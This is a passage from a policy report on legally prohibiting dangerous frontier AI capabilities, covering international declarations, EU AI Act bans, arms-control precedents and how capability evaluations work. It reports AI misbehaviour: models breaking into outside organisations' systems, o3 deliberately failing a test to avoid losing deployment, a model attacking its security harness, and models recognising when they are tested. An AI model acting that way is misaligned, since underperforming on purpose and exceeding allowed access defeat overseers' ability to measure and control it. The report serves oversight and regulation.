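In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, national leaders and the president of the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a prohibition, but somebody would still have to define the thresholds, and that is much of the work of drafting a capability ban.

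By 22 September, 21 countries had signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*).

On 9 November, nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and said they would publish non-sensitive evaluation results. Developers committed to having mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. They did not agree on what a model would have to do before they shut it down, which a red line would specify.

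The United States opposes global rules for AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI at the UN in September. The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

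The same government still made a narrow deal with China that week to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). Before those talks, the American treasury secretary said the two sides would also share testing methods (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

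On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Red-line campaigners had used the same phrase in 2025 for a binding international agreement, as Value the Markets' *AI's double-edged sword* shows. But the summary of the summit includes no specific ban, and Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, which a ban would need.

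In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). His deadline is almost a year later than the campaigners', and a risk framework would not have to include any bans.

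### A ban on malware-building AI

The EU could also add a frontier red line to Article 5. In the 2025 consultation, one government suggested banning AI systems intended for writing or spreading malicious code that might damage critical infrastructure, expose databases or threaten fundamental rights. The European Commission declined for the time being because existing law seemed sufficient. It cited the Cyber Solidarity Act, which deals with preparing for and responding to attacks, and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems.

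This answer works well for a criminal who sells a malware generator, because the 2013 directive already requires member states to punish people who intentionally distribute programs designed mainly for break-ins, if they intend someone to use the programs for such a crime. It is weaker for the developer of a frontier model, who designed the model for many purposes and wants no one to use it for attacks. But the suggested ban, limited to systems "intended" for malware, would not cover that model either unless its drafters added a safeguards test like the one in the deepfake ban.

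The Commission published its answer in May 2026, two months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. It had promised to keep monitoring the issue, and these incidents give it a reason to reconsider it. The case for a new ban would be stronger if the current inquiries showed that model providers' duties do not cover such incidents.

### Why Article 5 might be a guide

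The argument for applying the European experience to frontier models has three premises:

1. The European bans are the most developed legal prohibitions on AI.
2. Their main difficulties come from general features of drafting, such as the choice of trigger, and not from their particular subjects or from the EU's institutions.
3. Prohibitions on frontier models would share those features.

If all three are true, people who draft frontier red lines should expect much the same difficulties and can prepare for them.

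The first premise is true of the legal text. Ten practices have definitions, exceptions, responsible authorities and maximum fines, and the Commission has published guidelines with worked examples. Other international texts are much less detailed. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) mentions a non-binding UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, and a non-binding UN resolution calling on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

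Four months of enforcement, without a known fine, are too short a record to support any conclusion about deterrence. But some lessons do not depend on enforcement. The word "solely" in the crime prediction ban is enough to show that a police force might try to avoid the ban by adding an irrelevant input, and San Francisco's experience shows that officers can get around a ban by asking a neighbouring force for help.

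Product bans have a longer record. Randolph and Rotenberg cite lawn darts, which the American consumer safety regulator banned in 1988 after a few deaths. This is good evidence that a government can ban a product without waiting for many victims. It is little help in writing a ban on a model, because a lawn dart, unlike a model, can be recognised by sight.

### Difficulties that recur under other laws

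One way to test the second premise is to check whether the same difficulties arise under laws that other legislators wrote for other purposes, and several do. Data protection law also restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and judges had to stop a credit agency and its customers from avoiding that law by dividing the work between them. New Orleans allowed facial recognition only under narrow exceptions, but police still received live alerts from a private network. Before the ban on face scraping existed, data protection authorities had already failed to enforce the law against Clearview because it had no European assets.

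Experts at the Athens Roundtable ran into the same problems, though they were not discussing Article 5. According to The Future Society, participants said it would be hard to define "material" manipulation and to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Several feared that requiring quantifiable evidence would leave such harms unaddressed. An authority would face this difficulty with the companion chatbot that begs its users to stay.

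Other difficulties are specific to the EU, such as the late appointment of national authorities, the lower maximum fine for small companies and the postponed duty to log the use of live facial recognition. A country writing its own red lines for frontier AI can avoid these difficulties by not copying the arrangements that cause them.

The second premise therefore holds for triggers, exceptions and jurisdiction, but much less for institutions. Some of the definitions don't transfer either. For example, arguments about whether internet access is "unrelated" to a housing benefit would not help define a dangerous pathogen.

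### Are capabilities too different from uses?

The third premise is the most contested, partly because most of Article 5 concerns uses rather than capabilities. A use has a user, a date and usually a place, but a tester has to infer a capability from what a model does under certain conditions, and a different tester might get the same model to do more.

Some proposed red lines concern uses of AI, and the European experience applies to them quite directly. For example, an officer who approves every launch recommendation creates the same problem as a police officer who approves every crime prediction. The European experience also applies fairly closely to bans on behaviour, since they require an authority to establish what a system did and who is responsible for it.

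The deepfake ban is the closest comparison for red lines on capabilities, because an inspector tests what a system will readily produce. But the test covers the system together with its safeguards, and image generators are not known to perform worse when they are being tested. Researchers have observed advanced models behaving differently under observation, as participants at the Athens Roundtable noted, and Article 5 offers no tested way to deal with that.

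The European bans are least useful as a guide to a ban on developing superintelligence, because they apply only once a system is released or used.

### A handful of developers

Another objection is that frontier developers are few and well known. According to Communications of the ACM, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, works with six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk. An authority that enforces the ban on emotion recognition has to watch every employer in its country, whereas a frontier regulator could station an inspector inside each developer, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.

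This is a real advantage, because it largely removes the problem of finding offenders. But it may not last if the red line stays where it is. Participants in London warned that more efficient methods could produce advanced capabilities with much less computing power. A ban might cover an ability that only six companies' models have in 2026, but a few years later sixty companies might be able to build it, and some of them might publish the weights. The authority would then have to pursue many small, scattered operators, as the bodies that pursue nudification sites do.

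Having few developers also means that the companies that know most about where to set a threshold are the ones it would restrict. Their advice is useful, but legislators who relied on it alone might set a line that no member of the forum expected to cross.

### When a fine comes too late

A fine after a catastrophe would not help the victims, and the company might no longer exist to pay it. Critics can therefore argue that a law built around fines is a poor model for red lines meant to prevent pandemics or loss of control.

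The first reply is that the European fines punish a breach even if it causes no disaster. An authority can fine a company for releasing an image generator with weak safeguards even if no victim can be found. A ban on models that help with biological weapons could work the same way.

The size of the fine is a more serious problem. If a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could earn €3 billion by releasing a dangerous model three months before its competitors, it would still gain €1.6 billion after paying the maximum fine of €1.4 billion. Raising the maximum would help, but a company that believes it is close to an enormous breakthrough may accept almost any fine.

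The objection is a reason not to rely on fines, but it doesn't rule out a ban. The power to stop a release would matter more than the power to punish the company afterwards, and regulators would have to use it before anyone outside the company had a copy of the model.

### Rivals that do not join

The EU can take a member state that ignores Article 5 to court, but no court could hold the United States or China to a red line that the country had not accepted. Each may also fear that the other would cheat. Participants in London expected governments and companies to use the race with China to argue for exemptions, by claiming that superficial human oversight was enough.

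How much a country loses by acting alone depends on the red line. If it stops its companies' public chatbots from explaining how to spread a virus, it gives up almost nothing, because it gains no security from strangers having that knowledge. If it gives up models that can break into computer networks, it loses a weapon and a way to test its own defences. If it stops developing more capable models, it risks falling behind in most of the economy as well as in defence.

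Governments could therefore adopt the first of these red lines without waiting for their rivals. The European experience is most useful for such bans, because a large market can impose them on foreign companies that want to sell there. A halt to superintelligence would be much less attractive to a country acting alone, so its supporters would need an agreement between rivals.

The American position makes that unlikely soon, but not impossible. Washington rejects a global regulator, yet it has agreed to exchange warnings with Beijing, and both governments have said that humans should control nuclear weapons. These modest steps suggest that the two countries can accept limits when each believes it would also suffer from the other's mistakes.

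### Arms control as an alternative precedent

Arms control treaties deal with this problem of distrustful rivals, so they may be a better precedent than Article 5. Red-line campaigners cite the treaties on nuclear testing and biological weapons, according to Value the Markets. Seismometers in other countries can record a nuclear explosion, but a dangerous AI capability gives no such signal, so the treaties on chemical and biological weapons are a closer comparison.

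The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by purpose because many toxic chemicals are dual-use, and industry needs them. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but chlorine dropped on a town from a helicopter is a chemical weapon. The definition also covers poisons invented after the treaty was written.

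Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the quantity of a chemical that a country holds is evidence of its purpose, so proving purpose does not require a confession. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, for research, medicine and protection. International inspectors visit declared sites and check the figures. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The treaty did not prevent every violation, and inspectors found that Syria had used chlorine as a weapon after joining.

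A purpose-based definition would work less well for models than for chemicals. A hundred tonnes of sarin suggests a weapons purpose because nobody needs that much for research, but the same copy of a model can help both a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist. Neither the number of copies nor the file size indicates what the owner intends. A treaty that banned only models intended for weapons would leave out nearly every frontier model.

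The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a closer parallel to AI, and its history is discouraging. It also permits peaceful work, and the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then violated it by running a huge secret weapons programme. Countries later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. AI companies and governments could make the same argument against giving inspectors access to models.

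Several participants at the Athens Roundtable wanted to ask courts to interpret these treaties as covering AI, instead of negotiating new ones. The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives this some support. Its members may not assist anyone "in any way" with prohibited activities, and they must make those activities illegal for people on their territory. A court might decide that a government breaks its obligations if it knowingly lets a company offer such help. This would save years of negotiation, but it could not cover self-copying models, and international courts generally need the consent of the countries involved.

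A treaty on frontier models would still require domestic law, because arms control treaties bind governments, which then have to write rules for their own companies. Legislators would have to decide what triggers the rules, define exceptions and name an authority, and Article 5 is the more detailed precedent for those decisions. Arms control is the better guide to what rivals will demand before they accept the rules, above all some means of checking each other's compliance.

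### Licensing, audits and liability

Some people who take these dangers seriously oppose any ban. They argue that legislators cannot draw a sensible line around a technology that changes every few months. A line set too low would stop useful research in medicine and security, while one set too high would let companies treat everything below it as approved. They think the law should regulate how companies manage risk and leave the decision about each model to people who have examined it.

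Licensing is the strongest version of this approach. A company may not release a product, or perhaps even use it internally, until an authority has approved it, and the authority can refuse if the company has not shown that the product is safe. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drugs regulator, refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. She did not have to prove that the drug would deform unborn children, and no legislator had to foresee it. By contrast, an authority applying the European ban on manipulation has to prove that significant harm is at least likely.

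The participants in London discussed a variant that would need fewer civil servants. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, and licensed private certifiers would check each model against it. A company whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. The Future Society compares the certifiers to UL Solutions, which tests the safety of electrical and other products.

Private certification can also fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. PIP chose and paid the certifier, which did not discover the fraud. For frontier models, the authority could assign the certifiers and collect the fees, so a strict certifier would not lose customers.

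Audits without licences are easier for companies to accept. Many developers have already published safety policies that set their own limits, and participants in London suggested that regulators begin by checking whether companies keep to those limits. A regulator could start almost immediately, without a treaty or a perfect definition. But a company can rewrite its policy when a limit becomes inconvenient, unless the law prevents it.

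Liability leaves even more to the companies. If a developer must pay for all the harm its models cause, it has a reason to look for risks that no regulator has thought of. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains the main conditions that favor each approach. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, which is often true of AI, while regulation works better when the harm could exceed what a company can pay or when victims are unlikely to sue. A developer worth €500 billion that contributed to a pandemic costing €10 trillion could pay at most a twentieth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason for caution.

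To reduce this gap, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award extra damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Hugging Face might then recover far more than the cost of repairing its systems, and developers would pay for dangerous behaviour while they could still afford to. But a court would have to estimate how close the incident came to something much worse, and a model could cause a catastrophe without causing a smaller accident first.

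For most frontier models, licensing looks better than a ban because it puts the burden of proof on the company and allows for differences between models that a short prohibition would miss. But licensing still needs limits. Randolph and Rotenberg argue that an assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in "no go", and somebody must decide when it should.

That decision is hard to make once a finished model is up for approval. The developer may have spent billions on it, and the government may want the tax revenue or a military advantage. Under that pressure, officials may persuade themselves that the risk is acceptable. They have much less room to give way if legislators have already forbidden them to approve a model that would help almost anyone start a pandemic. A ban is therefore most useful for the few capabilities that legislators would never want licensed.

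## Proving that a model has a prohibited capability

To enforce a ban on a capability, an authority has to prove that a particular model has it. Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters, so the proof has to come from a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do under stated conditions. A good test can show that a model can break into a computer network, but it is much harder to show that a model cannot, as developers would have to do if a law required them to prove safety before release.

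### What an evaluation measures

Suppose a law prohibits models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Evaluators build a simulated company network, give the model a goal and let it work. Whether it succeeds depends partly on elicitation, which means the effort, tools and prompting evaluators use to bring out its full ability. A model that fails in a chat window may succeed once it can run programs, keep notes and correct its own mistakes.

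Test results also depend on how many tokens, the short fragments of text that models read and write, evaluators let a model use. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, runs them on a simulated network of about 20 computers called The Last Ones. It stops each run at 100 million tokens and averages ten runs. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved some results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test. If a law did not specify the limit, a developer could pass by choosing a low one.

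Even a model's name does not identify precisely enough which version was tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the company's preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures measure how well the refusals work, not what Astra could do for a thief who copied the model and removed them. Evaluators have to switch the safeguards off to find that out, and a ban on the capability itself requires the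 same kind of test. The ban on sexual deepfakes requires a test with safeguards on, because it depends on whether they are adequate.

The choice of score can also change the verdict. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 small challenges at least once in the company's tests. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It may still be the right measure for a ban on hacking ability if an attacker can keep trying, but the average success rate would be fairer where each failure alerts the defenders.

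Legislators should be wary of thresholds based on difficulty labels such as "hard". On another of Irregular's test sets, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 30% of the "medium" challenges and 39% of the "hard" ones. A ban on models that solve half of the medium challenges would have missed GPT-6 Astra, even though it did better on the challenges its evaluators considered more difficult.

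A legal test for a prohibited capability has to specify the version of the model, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts, the threshold score and the state of the safeguards. It should not specify the exact prompts, because developers could train a model to fail on them. It could instead require a minimum effort, for example that a team of experienced testers spend four weeks trying to get the best performance they can from the model.

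### What ten failures prove

Suppose evaluators run a model ten times on a simulated network and it fails every time. The developer might say that the model can't do it. But if the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the evaluators set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

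*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all ten runs of a break-in test, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still about 26%. A model with that success rate would fail all ten runs in about one test in twenty, and a criminal who let it try ten times would have a 95% chance of getting in.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still compatible with the result | Cost at $168 a run |
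|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $5,040 |
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $504,000 |

For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. The $168 is the cost of a typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the British test described below. Failed runs could cost more, because a model that never succeeds may use its whole budget. Even so, a company that spends billions on training can afford 300 runs. But no number of runs can lower the limit to zero, so a law that requires developers to prove the absence of a capability has to specify an acceptable success rate.

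The formula accounts only for chance. If the evaluators gave the model a broken tool, all 300 attempts might have failed for that reason. The limit also applies only to the tested network, and the model might do better on one with different software.

Successes are much stronger evidence, because a single documented success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Small samples are still a poor way to compare models. If the two checkpoints of Mythos had been equally capable, about a quarter of such comparisons would still have shown a gap of three or more successes.

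Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal. An authority that has to prove a model has the capability may need only a few successful runs, while a developer that has to rule it out needs hundreds of failed runs and good evidence that the testers were trying to elicit it.

### The hardest British test

The AI Security Institute's latest test comes close to checking whether a model would violate the hypothetical ban on models that break into well-defended networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

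Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, including The Last Ones, but it planted none in Zero Energy. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether a model could find its own way through a network whose security design experts had reviewed.

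GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run. If the institute had counted that run as a failure, the lower limit on the model's true success rate would have fallen from 76% to 66%. The difference hardly matters here, but in a closer case the developer and the authority would argue over it, so a legal test should state in advance how to count interrupted runs.

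Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists others. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no passwords, they in effect started as attackers with a foothold.

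The models had no internet access, which worked against them. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have hindered or helped the models, because there were fewer weaknesses to find but also less to search. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a different set-up might have brought out more ability. It adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or other prompts.

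This might not be enough to prove a breach of the imaginary ban. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a network nobody watches is not "well-defended", and that a model which starts with a foothold has not "broken in". An authority could answer that many real companies have nobody watching at night and that attackers often get a foothold by deceiving an employee. But the authority would be arguing after the test about what the law means, when the law's drafters could have settled that beforehand. For the next version of Zero Energy, the institute plans separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with a foothold.

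### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets out the company's own capability thresholds, the highest of which is called "Critical". A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, with no human involved. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

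Zero Energy bears on the condition about attacks from start to finish, and the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The models received only a general goal, and the institute describes their work as original security research. The evidence is weakest on the foothold, because the attack may not have covered the first stage. The network was simulated, so the test is not direct evidence for the condition about flaws in many real-world systems. For that condition, OpenAI relied on other evidence, including tests in which experts had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

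OpenAI's standard of proof is interesting for legislators because the company acted before it had confirmed that its model had reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had done so. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It did not state that Astra met the threshold until 1 September. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons.

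A "cannot rule out" standard suits capability testing because a model that fails ten runs may still have the capability. It also lets a developer act before the evidence is complete, but a cautious company may restrict a model that turns out to be harmless.

A "Critical" rating does not prohibit anything outright. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, added safeguards, limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and then released the model. It also decided for itself what "many", "hardened" and "novel" meant. Its framework, as revised in April 2025, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law could use the same threshold, but an outside body would have to judge when a model reaches it.

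### Models that can tell they are being tested

A test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the humans in the study. The models tested are now more than a year old.

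A model's ability to recognise a test matters because the model may then fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model documents suggesting that a high score in chemistry would stop its deployment. In some runs, o3 reasoned that it should fail on purpose and gave wrong answers. A capability ban would make this artificial situation real, because a high score would stop deployment.

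Evaluators do not yet have a reliable way to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its actual ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained some models to underperform and asked a second team to identify them, which the team could not do reliably. Prompting often failed to bring out the hidden ability. Further training on even one correct demonstration brought it out, but sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

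To enforce a ban, an authority has to prove only that a model has a prohibited ability, not that the model hid it. If a little extra training is enough for the model to break into a network, someone who steals the model can train it the same way. However, legislators would have to specify how much extra training testers may use, because with enough of it the testers would be teaching the model something new.

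Tests of whether a model will misbehave are more vulnerable. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never tried. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested, and a score of zero is consistent with both explanations.

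### Access on the developer's terms

The institute could test Astra without safeguards only because OpenAI supplied it in that form. According to Constantin, the institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results two weeks later, when the model was already on sale.

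Four days also leaves little time to collect enough runs for reliable statistics. The median run took 15.4 hours, so 12 runs in sequence would take more than a week, and the institute had to run several at once. To rule out a success rate above 1% in four days, it would have needed about 50 copies of the network running day and night. That may be possible, but an evaluator has to know about the access early enough to prepare.

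Access can come with conditions on what evaluators publish. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of its report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this condition and obtained information that outsiders rarely see. But a court would be reluctant to rely on evidence that the accused company had approved or could have blocked.

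Developers have sound reasons to want some control over outside testing, since a model that can break into networks is dangerous to share and a careless evaluator could let it escape or be stolen. OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies and "select" AI safety organisations, and to recommend security controls to outside testers. A law could keep the security controls but stop developers from choosing their testers. It could also guarantee testers a minimum period of access, a version of the model without safeguards, and the right to report results to the authority without the developer's approval.

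### Thresholds that age

The institute measures progress in hacking by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this time doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raised the projected growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold, and later models have exceeded both projections.

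Capability tests quickly become too easy. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test network The Last Ones. The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing another network, Zero Energy, which it expected to remain difficult for some time. Models solved it the first time it was used. A parliament that wrote either network into a statute would probably have had to amend the law before it took effect.

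Test answers can also leak into training data. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests models on known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen material about those flaws during training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. An authority that relied on the older version might have banned a model because it remembered material about the flaws from training.

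A legislature can avoid some of this by describing the prohibited ability in the statute and having an authority choose the test and replace it regularly. The description can last longer than the test, especially in biology, where helping a novice to start a pandemic will be just as unacceptable in 2030. In cybersecurity, even the description may become outdated as defences improve. A model that can break into a well-defended network in 2026 may fail against one in 2029 whose owners have used similar models to find and fix its weaknesses.

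Thresholds can also become pointless if they take effect too late. The institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If a ban starts to bind hosted models a year after the ability first appears, anyone may already be able to get it from open-weight models, which nobody controls. The ban would then remove the ability only from the products that are easiest to supervise.

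### Training compute and other substitutes

Evaluations are slow and contestable, so lawmakers also use proxies that are easier to observe than the capability itself. The best known is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

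Engineers estimate the number of calculations needed to train a typical language model by multiplying the parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, well above the limit.

The proxy's weakness has been visible since December 2024, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the limit. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a model based on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

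| Proxy | What an outsider can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, electricity, the developer's records | Efficient models, small specialised models, extra computing when the model is used |
| Scores on knowledge tests | Answers to a fixed set of questions | Whether the model can carry out a long task; leaked answers |
| The developer's revenue | Published accounts | Start-ups, state laboratories, hobbyists |
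| Number of users | Accounts and web traffic | Internal models, downloaded copies |

Combining proxies can help. California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts universities and small companies from those duties, including any small company that trains a dangerous model.

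*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer attention, but not using it alone to decide what developers must do about them. This seems right for a prohibition too, where regulators could use compute to decide which developers must submit a model for testing. If exceeding a compute threshold were itself the offence, the law would ban a very large model that translates poetry but allow a small model trained on virus data.

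### What an inspector could check

An inspector would want to know what a model can do, whether the model on sale is the one evaluators tested, and whether the developer has any undeclared models. The available methods are much more reliable for some of these questions than for others.

| Method | What an inspector could learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents and staff interviews | What the developer tested, found and decided | Ready, but depends on honest records or whistleblowers |
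| Testing the public product | Whether the safeguards work | Ready |
| Testing without safeguards | What the model can do | Ready, though access is still largely voluntary |
| Further training and study of the model's internals | Abilities that the model may be hiding | Usable in research, unreliable as proof |
| Chip sales, electricity use and satellite images | Whether a large data centre exists | Ready, but cannot reveal what the chips are doing |
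| Monitoring devices on or beside the chips | Whether a data centre is running a large undeclared training run | Mostly designs and prototypes |

Documents are the easiest evidence to start with. If a developer's internal report shows that a model helped novices with a dangerous experiment, the authority may not need its own test. The developer could also record a cryptographic hash of the tested model, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single parameter, to help check that the model on sale is the same one. Computing a hash is routine, but there is no routine way to prove to a suspicious outsider that a distant data centre is running the model with that hash.

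Undeclared models are the hardest problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. If one layer failed, another might still catch a violation. The report concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

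Most of these layers were designed for data centres with thousands of advanced chips. They could reveal a secret training run of frontier size, but they would miss a small biology model trained at a university. They also could not establish what a model can do. If a monitor detected an undeclared run in another country, inspectors would still need access to the model to test it, and the government hiding it would have strong reasons to refuse.

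A country that regulates its own developers can do without most of this technology, because it can order access, question employees and fine a company that lies. An agreement between the United States and China would need the monitoring devices much more, and each side would also want to be sure that the other's devices were not copying its models. Until such devices exist, the two governments could start by running the same agreed test on their own models and exchanging only the results, though neither could be certain that the other had tested its best model.

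## A sample prohibition, clause by clause

Even if two governments trusted each other's test results, they would still have to agree on which abilities to ban in AI models and what happens if a model has one. The text below is an attempt to specify both for a single ability, breaking into well-defended computer networks. It is this report's own illustration, not a bill proposed by any legislature or campaign group, and its figures are only examples.

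### The draft

1. **Trigger.** This law applies to any AI model that, given only a goal, can take control of a well-defended computer network from outside without human help. The authority assesses this ability with the model's safeguards switched off.
2. **Starting point.** Nobody may release such a model or use it internally, except for tests by a named team in a sealed environment or with approval under clause 4. A model that enters an outside system without the owner's permission counts as released.
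3. **Test.** A model has this ability if it succeeds in at least 10 of 100 attempts. The authority chooses a network that meets a published security standard, keeps its design secret and has defenders respond to alarms. Independent testers get four weeks and up to $2,000 per attempt, and repeat any attempt that a technical fault interrupts. If the developer refuses the test, the authority may presume that the model has the ability.
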